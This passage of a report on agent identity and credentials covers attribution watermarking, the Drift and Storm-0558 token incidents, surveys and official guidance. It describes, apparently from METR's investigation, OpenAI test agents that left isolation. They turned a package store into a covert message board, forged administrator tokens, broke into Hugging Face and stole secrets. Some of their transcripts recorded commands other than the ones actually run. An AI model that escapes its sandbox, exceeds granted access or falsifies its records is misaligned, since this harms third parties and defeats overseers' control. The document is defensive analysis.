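| The same, plus replays | A claim about what caused the harm |
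| The same, confirmed by independent recorders in other organisations | A claim that a named person or organisation was responsible |

By this standard, the eight log entries in the invoice example would support only a hypothesis unless the company had protected them in advance. That seems too strict for deciding whether to block the reader agent, because a block is easy to undo. It makes more sense for a court case, which is one of the uses Sardianos and colleagues intend for the design.

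Replay may also be impossible when a provider changes its model without notice. Even if the model stays the same, results would vary. In Zhou's earlier tests, some models repeated their outputs closely and others hardly at all.

#### When the records are gone

Sometimes only an agent system's final text survives, such as when someone copies it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to identify which agent wrote each part. Their method, implicit execution tracing, gives every agent a secret key that changes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment by too little for a reader to notice. An auditor with the keys measures how well each stretch of text matches each agent's key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

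With four to six agents, the method identified the right author for 81.8% to 86.7% of the text. Two existing watermarking methods, which Nian and colleagues adapted for comparison, did so for 74.4% to 84.2%. The hidden signals did not measurably reduce accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, though this test used only one small model.

In a harder test, Nian and colleagues tried to identify which agent had caused a task to fail. They analyzed transcripts from a public benchmark in three ways, with and without the hidden signals. The table shows how often the analysis named the right agent.

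| Transcript | Without hidden signals | With hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2% to 54.3% | 33.1% to 54.2% |
| Agents' names removed | 0% to 4.2% | 21.5% to 24.5% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 24.5% to 33.5% | 35.3% to 37.0% |

The improvement after removing the names is large, but the comparison is not very demanding, because without names the other methods have almost no way to identify the right agent. A random choice among four agents would be right 25% of the time. Even with every message and name available, the automated analysis identified the responsible agent in only about a third to a half of cases. The cases were ordinary failures, and an attacker trying to mislead the investigator would probably make the task harder.

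Nian and colleagues assume that every agent's software adds the signal honestly, and they did not test attempts to remove or forge it. An attacker who controls the reader agent's software could turn the signal off. The signal also weakens if another agent extensively rewrites the text. A company that rents its model would need the provider to add the signal, because the method changes how the model chooses its words.

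A statistical signal would be of little use for invoice 902, because a supplier's name, an amount and an account number contain too little text for one. The accounting system's log entry, however, identifies token R2, which the identity service issued to the reader agent.

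## Incidents involving stolen or shared credentials

In the invented invoice attack, the records were enough to trace the false invoice to a single email. Investigators of real incidents have often had less evidence. Public accounts of three incidents are detailed enough to trace the credentials: the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chat product; the 2023 forgery of Microsoft login tokens, which involved no AI agents; and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents.

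### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers can connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep client records. The connections rely on OAuth tokens, so anyone who steals the tokens can use the connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how an attacker used stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The report does not explain how the attacker got the tokens. It also describes no manipulation of the chat agent's language model, which the attacker did not need because the tokens were enough to get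 access.

#### What the tokens reached

The attacker first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, then exported records. One published query retrieves up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose of the theft was to find such credentials.

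A list of the tokens' permissions would have understated the danger. The tokens gave the attacker access to Salesforce, and any AWS key an employee had pasted into a support case gave the attacker direct access to AWS as well.

Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

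The email tokens gave the attacker access only to the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not to any other account at the same company.

#### Finding the thief in the logs

The attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to check them for unusual activity by the Drift connection user, sign-ins by the Drift application, and the text of the queries. Because Drift's activity was logged under its own name, customers could search for it without going through every employee's activity.

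The name did not distinguish the attacker from Drift, because both presented the same tokens. To distinguish them, Google published the network addresses the attacker had used, many of which belonged to the anonymity network Tor, and the names the attacker's software sent when it connected.

On August 20, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, including the refresh tokens that could have been used to get new ones. They could shut out the application without resetting every employee's password, which is an intended benefit of separate identities.

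Giving Drift a separate identity would probably have changed little else, since it seems to have had one already. This is an inference from Google's advice on the logs, and some customers may have connected Drift through an employee's account instead. Narrower permissions, such as ones that kept Drift from reading old support cases, would probably have helped more. Sender-constrained tokens might also have helped, but only if Salesloft had kept the private keys where the attacker could not reach them.

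### Storm-0558

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that several investigators link to the Chinese government. The group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

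The group had a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could make its own tokens without anyone's password. A service that receives a signed token checks the signature and then accepts the name in the token, so anyone who holds the key can impersonate any user.

This key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Tokens signed with it should not have worked for organisations' email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let them through. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world."

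Separate identities offer no protection here. If the mailboxes had belonged to a thousand agents, each with its own identity, the group could presumably have forged a token for each. The separation between Microsoft's consumer and enterprise signing keys should have contained the theft, but it failed because the email service accepted both. The mistake is similar to a tool server not checking a token's audience.

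#### How the State Department noticed

State Department staff first noticed unusual access to the department's email on June 15, through a log of mailbox use. The next day, they received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi," a rule they had written to analyze a record of who had opened which messages. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

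They had that record only because the department paid for a more expensive Microsoft license. Customers with the ordinary license could not see such records. The Board later recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logs at no extra charge.

Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen a password or taken over someone's device. It discovered on June 26, ten days after the State Department's call, that the tokens had not come from its identity system.

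#### Use without a record of issue

If an identity service did not issue a token, its log should contain no entry for that token. The Board's finding therefore suggests a way to detect forgery, which is to look for tokens that a service has accepted but the identity service never issued. In the invoice workflow, a forged payments token might leave these records:

| Source | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payments system | 10:14:20. Sent payment 77. Token: X9. User: manager. Agent: payment agent |
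| Identity log | No entry for X9 |

A stolen token, unlike a forged one, would appear in the identity log as issued to its rightful holder. The identity log alone would not reveal forgery or theft, because a forger never contacts the identity service and a thief may not need to.

The comparison works only if the identity service records every token it issues and the payments system records the identifier of every token it accepts. The company would also have to compare the user, audience and expiry time, because a forger could copy the identifier of a genuine token. Missing or delayed log entries would cause false alarms. If agents narrowed their own tokens, as macaroons allow, the company would have to match the narrowed tokens by the identifier of the original token.

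The Storm-0558 intrusion supports the reasoning behind this method but did not test it. The State Department detected the intrusion by noticing unusual mailbox access, and Microsoft recognized the forged tokens only after investigating. An automatic comparison might have detected the intrusion in May, but that depends on what Microsoft's systems recorded at the time.

Investigators could not answer some questions from any log. Microsoft dated the intrusion to May 15, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but still did not know nine months after discovering the intrusion.

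In 2021 the group also stole an ordinary token from an engineer whose device it had compromised, and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. Microsoft believes this break-in was connected to the later one but has given no specific evidence. Even a sender-constrained token might not have prevented the 2021 break-in, because the group controlled the engineer's device.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

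In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' attempts to solve their tasks by unintended means.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards turned off.

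#### The credential that OpenAI's agents shared

The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. From May onwards, agents used this credential to leave one another notes in the store without needing to exploit a flaw, and the store gradually became a message board.

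On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then created two administrator accounts. OpenAI's responders discovered unauthorized administrator access on July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the store. That day and the next, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt store.

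Giving each agent its own credential would probably not have prevented this incident. METR notes that agents could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and that the store did not separate its users' activity. An agent with its own low-level credential could presumably have exploited the same flaw. The likely benefit, also an inference, is that the store's log could have recorded which agent created the administrator accounts.

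#### What the agents obtained at Hugging Face

OpenAI's account describes in some detail the credentials that agents found and used, and the table lists some of the most important. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, called clusters.

| Credential | Where agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tokens belonging to Hugging Face users | A public dataset | Write access to the platform through those users' accounts |
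| Temporary credentials of one production machine | A compromised worker (a program that processes datasets) | Information about that machine and the program on it |
| Secret for a tool that manages access to clusters | A compromised worker whose account could read it | A list of about 54 Kubernetes destinations and administrator-level viewing of a cluster |
| Key to the company's private network | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Internal systems, including code repositories |
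| Material for signing tokens | Hugging Face's production systems | A forged token, used to download a 731-megabyte private file |

Agents also obtained database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging service, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. They eventually ran their own commands on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

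The credentials in the second and third rows belonged to programs or machines, not people, but they differed in how much they permitted. A GPT-5.6 agent used a machine's temporary credentials to request wider information and stored secrets, and Kubernetes denied the requests. Another agent found that a compromised worker's account could read the access tool's secret, which gave access to far more.

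But the refusal blocked only one route. Hundreds of agents were trying different approaches, so a single credential with excessive permissions could be enough, and an agent that found one often shared it with the others. The agent that found the 14 user tokens posted them on the message board, which in effect became a shared pool of credentials that no administrator had set up. A GPT-5.6 agent later took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

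Separate identities can't prevent this if agents hold bearer tokens. Sender-constrained tokens would probably have made the posted tokens less useful, but the agent with the private key could still have made requests on behalf of the others, or posted the key too.

Tailscale makes the private-network software whose key the agents stole. The company has argued that workload identity federation, which gives programs short-lived access instead of a long-lived key, could have reduced the risk. This is an inference by a company that sells the product.

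#### The alerts at both companies

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together indicated a compromise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* gives a later count of roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

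When Hugging Face announced the incident on July 16, it still did not know which model the agents ran on. Its log showed what the attackers had done on its systems, but OpenAI held the records of why they had done it.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the company's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The two administrator accounts were already a day old. An alert about new administrators could have revealed them nine days before responders found them, though the June 27 decision makes it doubtful that anyone would have stopped the agents.

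The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related requests by roles connected with Artifactory. The alert is good evidence that records of such requests can reveal a compromised agent. But it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

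Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and created another administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. An attacker therefore keeps access longer when people take longer to understand an alert.

On July 13, the agents had also stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign tokens and forged an administrator token. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found the key material left behind and forged a new administrator token. As with Storm-0558, anyone with the key could make more credentials, so revoking a single token would have achieved little.

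Stolen credentials linked the two companies' investigations, much as token identifiers join separate logs in the invoice example. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. It had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

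#### Working out which agent did what

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the three first had to work out which agent had written what.

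Agents signed their messages with names they had made up. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task chose a similar name, which METR gives as PHASEONE[big]. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. A name that an agent gives itself also doesn't prove who sent a message, because any other agent could use it.

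METR therefore matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that sent them. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators looked for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

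With individual credentials and a log of their use, the investigators could probably have looked up the sender of most messages directly, but they would still have needed the transcripts to understand how work was delegated. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. These assignments were only messages, so an identity service would not be expected to record them.

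At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were also false, because they contained tool calls whose recorded command was not the one that ran. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that nobody edited the logs afterwards, since an unedited log can still contain results that were false when they were recorded.

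The message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had held administrator access to the store. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and considers it unlikely that they changed the board much.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, once leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that they had also lied. Its account is therefore more reliable on the overall pattern than on any one agent.

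Knowing the exact sender of every message might not have helped responders much during the attack. Blocking one agent out of 700 would have made little difference, and the responders eventually stopped the whole set of tests. OpenAI is now building tools to halt agents by workload, type or task. Individual identities would probably be most useful for these tools if each one recorded the agent's group, as Microsoft does by linking an agent to its template.

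### Limits of the case reports

The three incidents are public because somebody detected them and they were too serious to keep quiet. If an identity service refuses a compromised agent's request and an administrator blocks the agent ten minutes later, the company has little to announce. Published cases therefore include more failures than successes, so counting them would not show how often separate identities work. They also exclude attacks that nobody noticed, and the attack on the State Department might have gone unnoticed if the department had bought the cheaper license.

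None of the three incidents involved an attacker steering one agent in a chain, as in the invoice attack. Drift's tokens worked without the chat agent. Storm-0558 attacked human users' mailboxes. No outside attacker instructed OpenAI's agents, which coordinated mostly as equals. Researchers have demonstrated attacks closer to the invoice example, but only in tests.

Accounts of an incident can also change long after it ends. Google widened its description of the Drift theft two days after publishing it. In September 2023, Microsoft said the stolen signing key had most probably come from a crash file. It soon realized it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used public evidence to report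 many previously unknown actions by the agents, including searches of Hugging Face's internal messages.

Most of the reports come from organisations with something at stake. METR was more independent and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information. METR's investigation did not cover the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so the public account of the identity-related alert comes only from OpenAI.

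Each incident happened once, under one arrangement of credentials. When OpenAI took away the shared Artifactory credential in early July, it also rebuilt the store and changed other restrictions, so the agents' later behavior doesn't isolate the effect of removing the credential. The closest thing to a comparison is between the two credentials that agents took from Hugging Face's workers, one of which gave access to very little and the other to a great deal. That comparison supports giving each credential few permissions, but it is not evidence about whether agents should share an identity.

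## What organisations do and what official guidance asks of them

The incident reports cover only a few companies, all of which had something go wrong. Surveys reach hundreds of organisations, but the answers depend on how well staff know their own systems. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of respondents in one survey could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" across all the cloud and company-server environments where their agents run. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% couldn't in any, and 16% were unsure.

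### Surveys of agent credentials

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, collected 285 responses to an online survey of IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

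Strata says the 28% can trace actions to a "human sponsor," but the alliance's wording is broader. The 28% could include a company that can trace an agent's actions to the scheduling program that started it, but not to the person responsible. The share that can always find a person may therefore be lower. Strata also reports that 44% of organisations use static API keys for agents, but the alliance's figure includes those that only plan to. Strata's figure of 35% for shared service accounts may also include planned use.

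A second alliance survey, with 228 responses from January 2026, asked more directly about identities. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports which identities agents use when they act:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
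| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The figures add up to 174%, so respondents must have been able to choose several answers. An organisation that gives one agent its own identity and runs fifty others under a shared account would count in both rows. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it can't support Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity. A workload identity might also belong to a single agent or to an application that runs several.

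An agent with its own identity doesn't necessarily have its own permissions. Only 18% of respondents said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions, half the share that gives at least some agents a dedicated identity. Another 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request. Just over half said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, 29% said this happens rarely or never, and 19% didn't know.

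The title of the alliance's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), overstates another result. In the survey, 32% could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly," and the two-thirds in the title include everyone else, even anyone who could distinguish them fairly clearly.

Baron also reports that 25% strongly agreed and 44% somewhat agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator. These figures are close to those in the Strata survey, where 28% could trace actions in all environments and 46% in some. The difference between Baron's combined 69% and Strata's 28% is probably mostly due to wording. Both surveys suggest that about a quarter of organisations are confident they can trace agents' actions, and that a little under half can do so with limitations. Neither result shows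 whether they could name every agent in a chain, as someone investigating the false invoice would need to do.

If the 285 respondents to the Strata survey were a random sample, the 28% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The alliance doesn't describe either sample as random, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. In the Aembit survey, 18% of respondents reported no use of agents, so some answers may describe plans. Both sponsors sell remedies for the problems their surveys report.

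In a third survey, published in April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 65% of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident in the past 12 months and that 82% had unknown agents on their systems. Token Security, which sells identity-based security for agents, sponsored the survey. An overall incident rate can't show whether separate identities help. That would require comparing organisations that use separate credentials with organisations that share them. Even then, organisations with better logs might report more incidents because they notice more.

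### Tool servers that ask for no credential

An agent's identity makes little difference if a server accepts requests from anyone. The security company Knostic searched the public internet for Model Context Protocol servers and found 1,862 (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*, 2025). It checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 disclosed their lists of tools without authentication.

Knostic searched for servers that answered an opening request from a client that had not logged in, so its sample excluded any server that demanded a credential first. The result therefore doesn't rule out that other servers at the time required a login. The manual check was still useful, because a server could have answered the opening request and then refused to list its tools. But Knostic never tried to use a tool, so some servers in the sample may have required a credential for that.

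SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that another security company, Bitsight, had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization controls. Bitsight's *It's 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* notes that the protocol makes authorization optional.

A newer and larger scan comes from Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Censys, which maps systems connected to the internet, counted 12,520 reachable services on April 28, 2026, and more than 21,000 by May 6. It had begun scanning only on April 24, so the increase may reflect wider coverage more than new servers. About 91% of the services in the April count listed at least one tool. Some of the tools were powerful:

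- 1,056 services offered direct access to databases.
- About 90 had tools with names such as "run_command," which suggest that a stranger could run programs on the machine.
- 9 appeared to handle payments.

Censys didn't use any of the tools either, and it suspected that one server displaying what looked like API keys was a decoy. Other servers may be open on purpose, since a service such as a weather forecast has little need for a login. The scan also can't establish what share of all servers require authentication, because it can't count those on private networks. But it found thousands of servers that disclose their tools to anyone who connects. Of these, 89.4% reported using a version of the protocol that already supported OAuth, so their operators could have added authorization without waiting for a new standard.

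If the accounting system's tool server were open in this way, the reader agent could call every tool on it, regardless of what its token permitted. The identity service would have no record of these calls because the agent would not need a token to make them.

### What six security agencies recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published non-binding guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The six agencies come from five countries, with two from the United States. The table applies four of their recommendations to the invoice workflow.

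| Recommendation | Effect in the invoice workflow | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own keys or certificates, and refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry | The payments system rejects an agent that nobody registered | An attacker steers a registered agent |
| Set an expiry time for delegations and record the chain of grants | The payment agent loses its delegated authority soon after the job | An attacker acts before the delegation expires |
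| Log identity and privilege changes, and audit them regularly | An auditor can see who gave the reader agent permission to send money | An agent misuses permissions it already had |
| Keep agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs | The reader agent can't delete the record of its refused request | An agent's software reports false information to the log |

The second recommendation is ambiguous. The agencies would prohibit agents from starting "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains." Read literally, this might allow an unapproved delegation that had a timer and a record. The agencies probably mean that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record, but a company writing its own policy should state all three requirements plainly.

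They also suggest dividing work among roles such as "Orchestrator," "Reader" and "Actuator," which closely match the coordinator, reader agent and payment agent. Each role should have only the permissions it needs, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

An example in the guidance shows why agents should not have write access to logs. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs no matter who asks. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

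This rule is harder to apply to workflow traces. The agencies want companies to record prompts, tool calls and agents' internal reasoning, and some of this information can come only from the agents' own software. A company could let that software add entries to a separate store but not change or delete them.

#### Why the procurement logs look legitimate

The agencies' procurement scenario, described earlier, shows that some of these measures achieve little when an agent has too many permissions. The company reviews the agent's broad access only at deployment, so nobody narrows that access before the attacker uses it.

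The agent is registered, its key is valid and the attacker needs no additional permission, so an identity-layer log might contain no refusals or privilege changes. The service logs also look normal, because they correctly record the activity under a trusted agent's name. The agencies say this delays detection.

To detect the attack, the company would need information from outside the agent's account, such as a supplier's copy of the original contract. The agencies similarly recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

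#### How much evidence supports the guidance

The agencies use hypothetical scenarios and report no tests of the measures they recommend. They acknowledge that current agent evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. They say these limitations make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible."

The six agencies' advice still deserves some weight because much of it applies long-standing security principles such as least privilege, but their agreement shouldn't be counted as six independent tests. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace agents' actions, keep them within the authority a person had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

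The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sending payments does not seem to be such a task, even if the payment agent has its own identity.

### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to build and document working examples of agent identity systems. In the project's concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments by April 2. Their questions included whether an agent's identity should last for only one task, how to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

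The first phase would cover agents that an organisation controls, in uses such as office work, security and software development. It would not cover agents from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, SPIFFE and several other existing standards as candidates. The final result would be a practice guide based on systems that NIST builds in its laboratory from commercially available products.

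The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on the project. In a separate NIST inquiry about agent security in general, organisations including Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation called for unique agent credentials, limited permissions and very fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Okta and Cloudflare sell products that manage access, so they also have a commercial interest in these measures.

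NIST drew on comments about the concept paper for its post on agent identity. In the post, NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates them. NIST considers this harder for consumer services, where a company may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for software flaws or abandoned credentials to get more, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

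The project's current page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI," for "Super Intelligence," where the concept paper used "AI," and lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments." NIST has published a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and now accepts feedback continuously.

The laboratory work could provide evidence that the guidance lacks. A working example would show that an organisation can combine the standards using products it can buy. To show that the combination limits an attack, NIST would also have to compromise one of the agents and measure what that agent could reach. Such a test would fit the project, because Booth and colleagues asked which measures limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

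### Practitioners' objections

#### Too many identities

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 58% of organisations in the Strata survey estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 within a year. Registering a few hundred agents by hand seems manageable, but registering every running copy would not be, so some protocol designs let a platform issue identities automatically.

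Keeping the register accurate may be harder than creating it. Only 21% of organisations had a real-time inventory of their agents. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that 40% could not discover or register agents in real time, and that 37% had problems managing agents over their lifetime. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 21% in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

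Separate identities could make this worse by leaving more abandoned credentials for an attacker to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. An abandoned identity is much less dangerous if it can no longer get a token.

#### Engineering cost

Baron asked how much engineering time an organisation needs to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent:

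| Time per agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 17% |
| 1 to 3 days | 23% |
| 4 to 10 days | 20% |
| More than 10 days | 7% |
| Unsure | 32% |

About 60% of those who gave an estimate said three days or less. At three days each, 100 agents would still take 300 days of engineering work. Baron suggests that this effort may lead teams to use shared accounts and long-lived credentials as shortcuts.

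The figures cover every kind of authentication, including shared accounts, so they don't show how much extra work a separate identity takes. Setting up the tenth agent on a platform that issues identities automatically might take minutes. A commenter from Atsign, which develops such a system, argues on NIST's post that people choose insecure arrangements because they are quick, and that guidance won't change this unless the secure option becomes the easiest one. NIST makes the same point about consumer services.

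#### Delay

The main obstacles reported from the Strata survey don't include slow responses, although the survey may not have offered that option. In the prototype tests described earlier, creating and checking tokens took a few milliseconds, while a model's work took seconds. If each of the six token exchanges in the invoice workflow took 50 milliseconds, they would add 0.3 seconds to the job.

The six agencies also recommend checking every request with a central policy service, so the delay could matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. A company could place that service close to its agents, but it would still need a plan for an outage.

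#### Older systems

Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules* reports that respondents' main concerns in the Strata survey included integration with older systems and the lack of agent identity standards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via NHI* reports another survey, in which 92% of respondents were not confident that their older identity systems could manage the risks from AI and other non-human identities. The alliance conducted that survey with Oasis Security, which sells products for managing such identities.

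The usual solution is a gateway like the one described earlier for a payments system that accepts only one key. It lets a company give agents separate identities before it replaces the old system, but the company then has to maintain the gateway as well.

#### Valid permission for the wrong action

Some practitioners doubt that identity addresses the main risk. One reader commented on NIST's post that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The false invoice is an example, because the payment agent has permission to send the money.

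Many organisations use human approval to cover this gap. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 62% of respondents in the Strata survey required a person to approve agents' financial transactions. The six agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

NIST warns, however, that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. A manager who had to approve 200 invoices a week might well approve the false one. If the payment software asked for approval only when a supplier's bank account was new or had changed, the manager would have far fewer requests to read, and the false invoice would still be among them.
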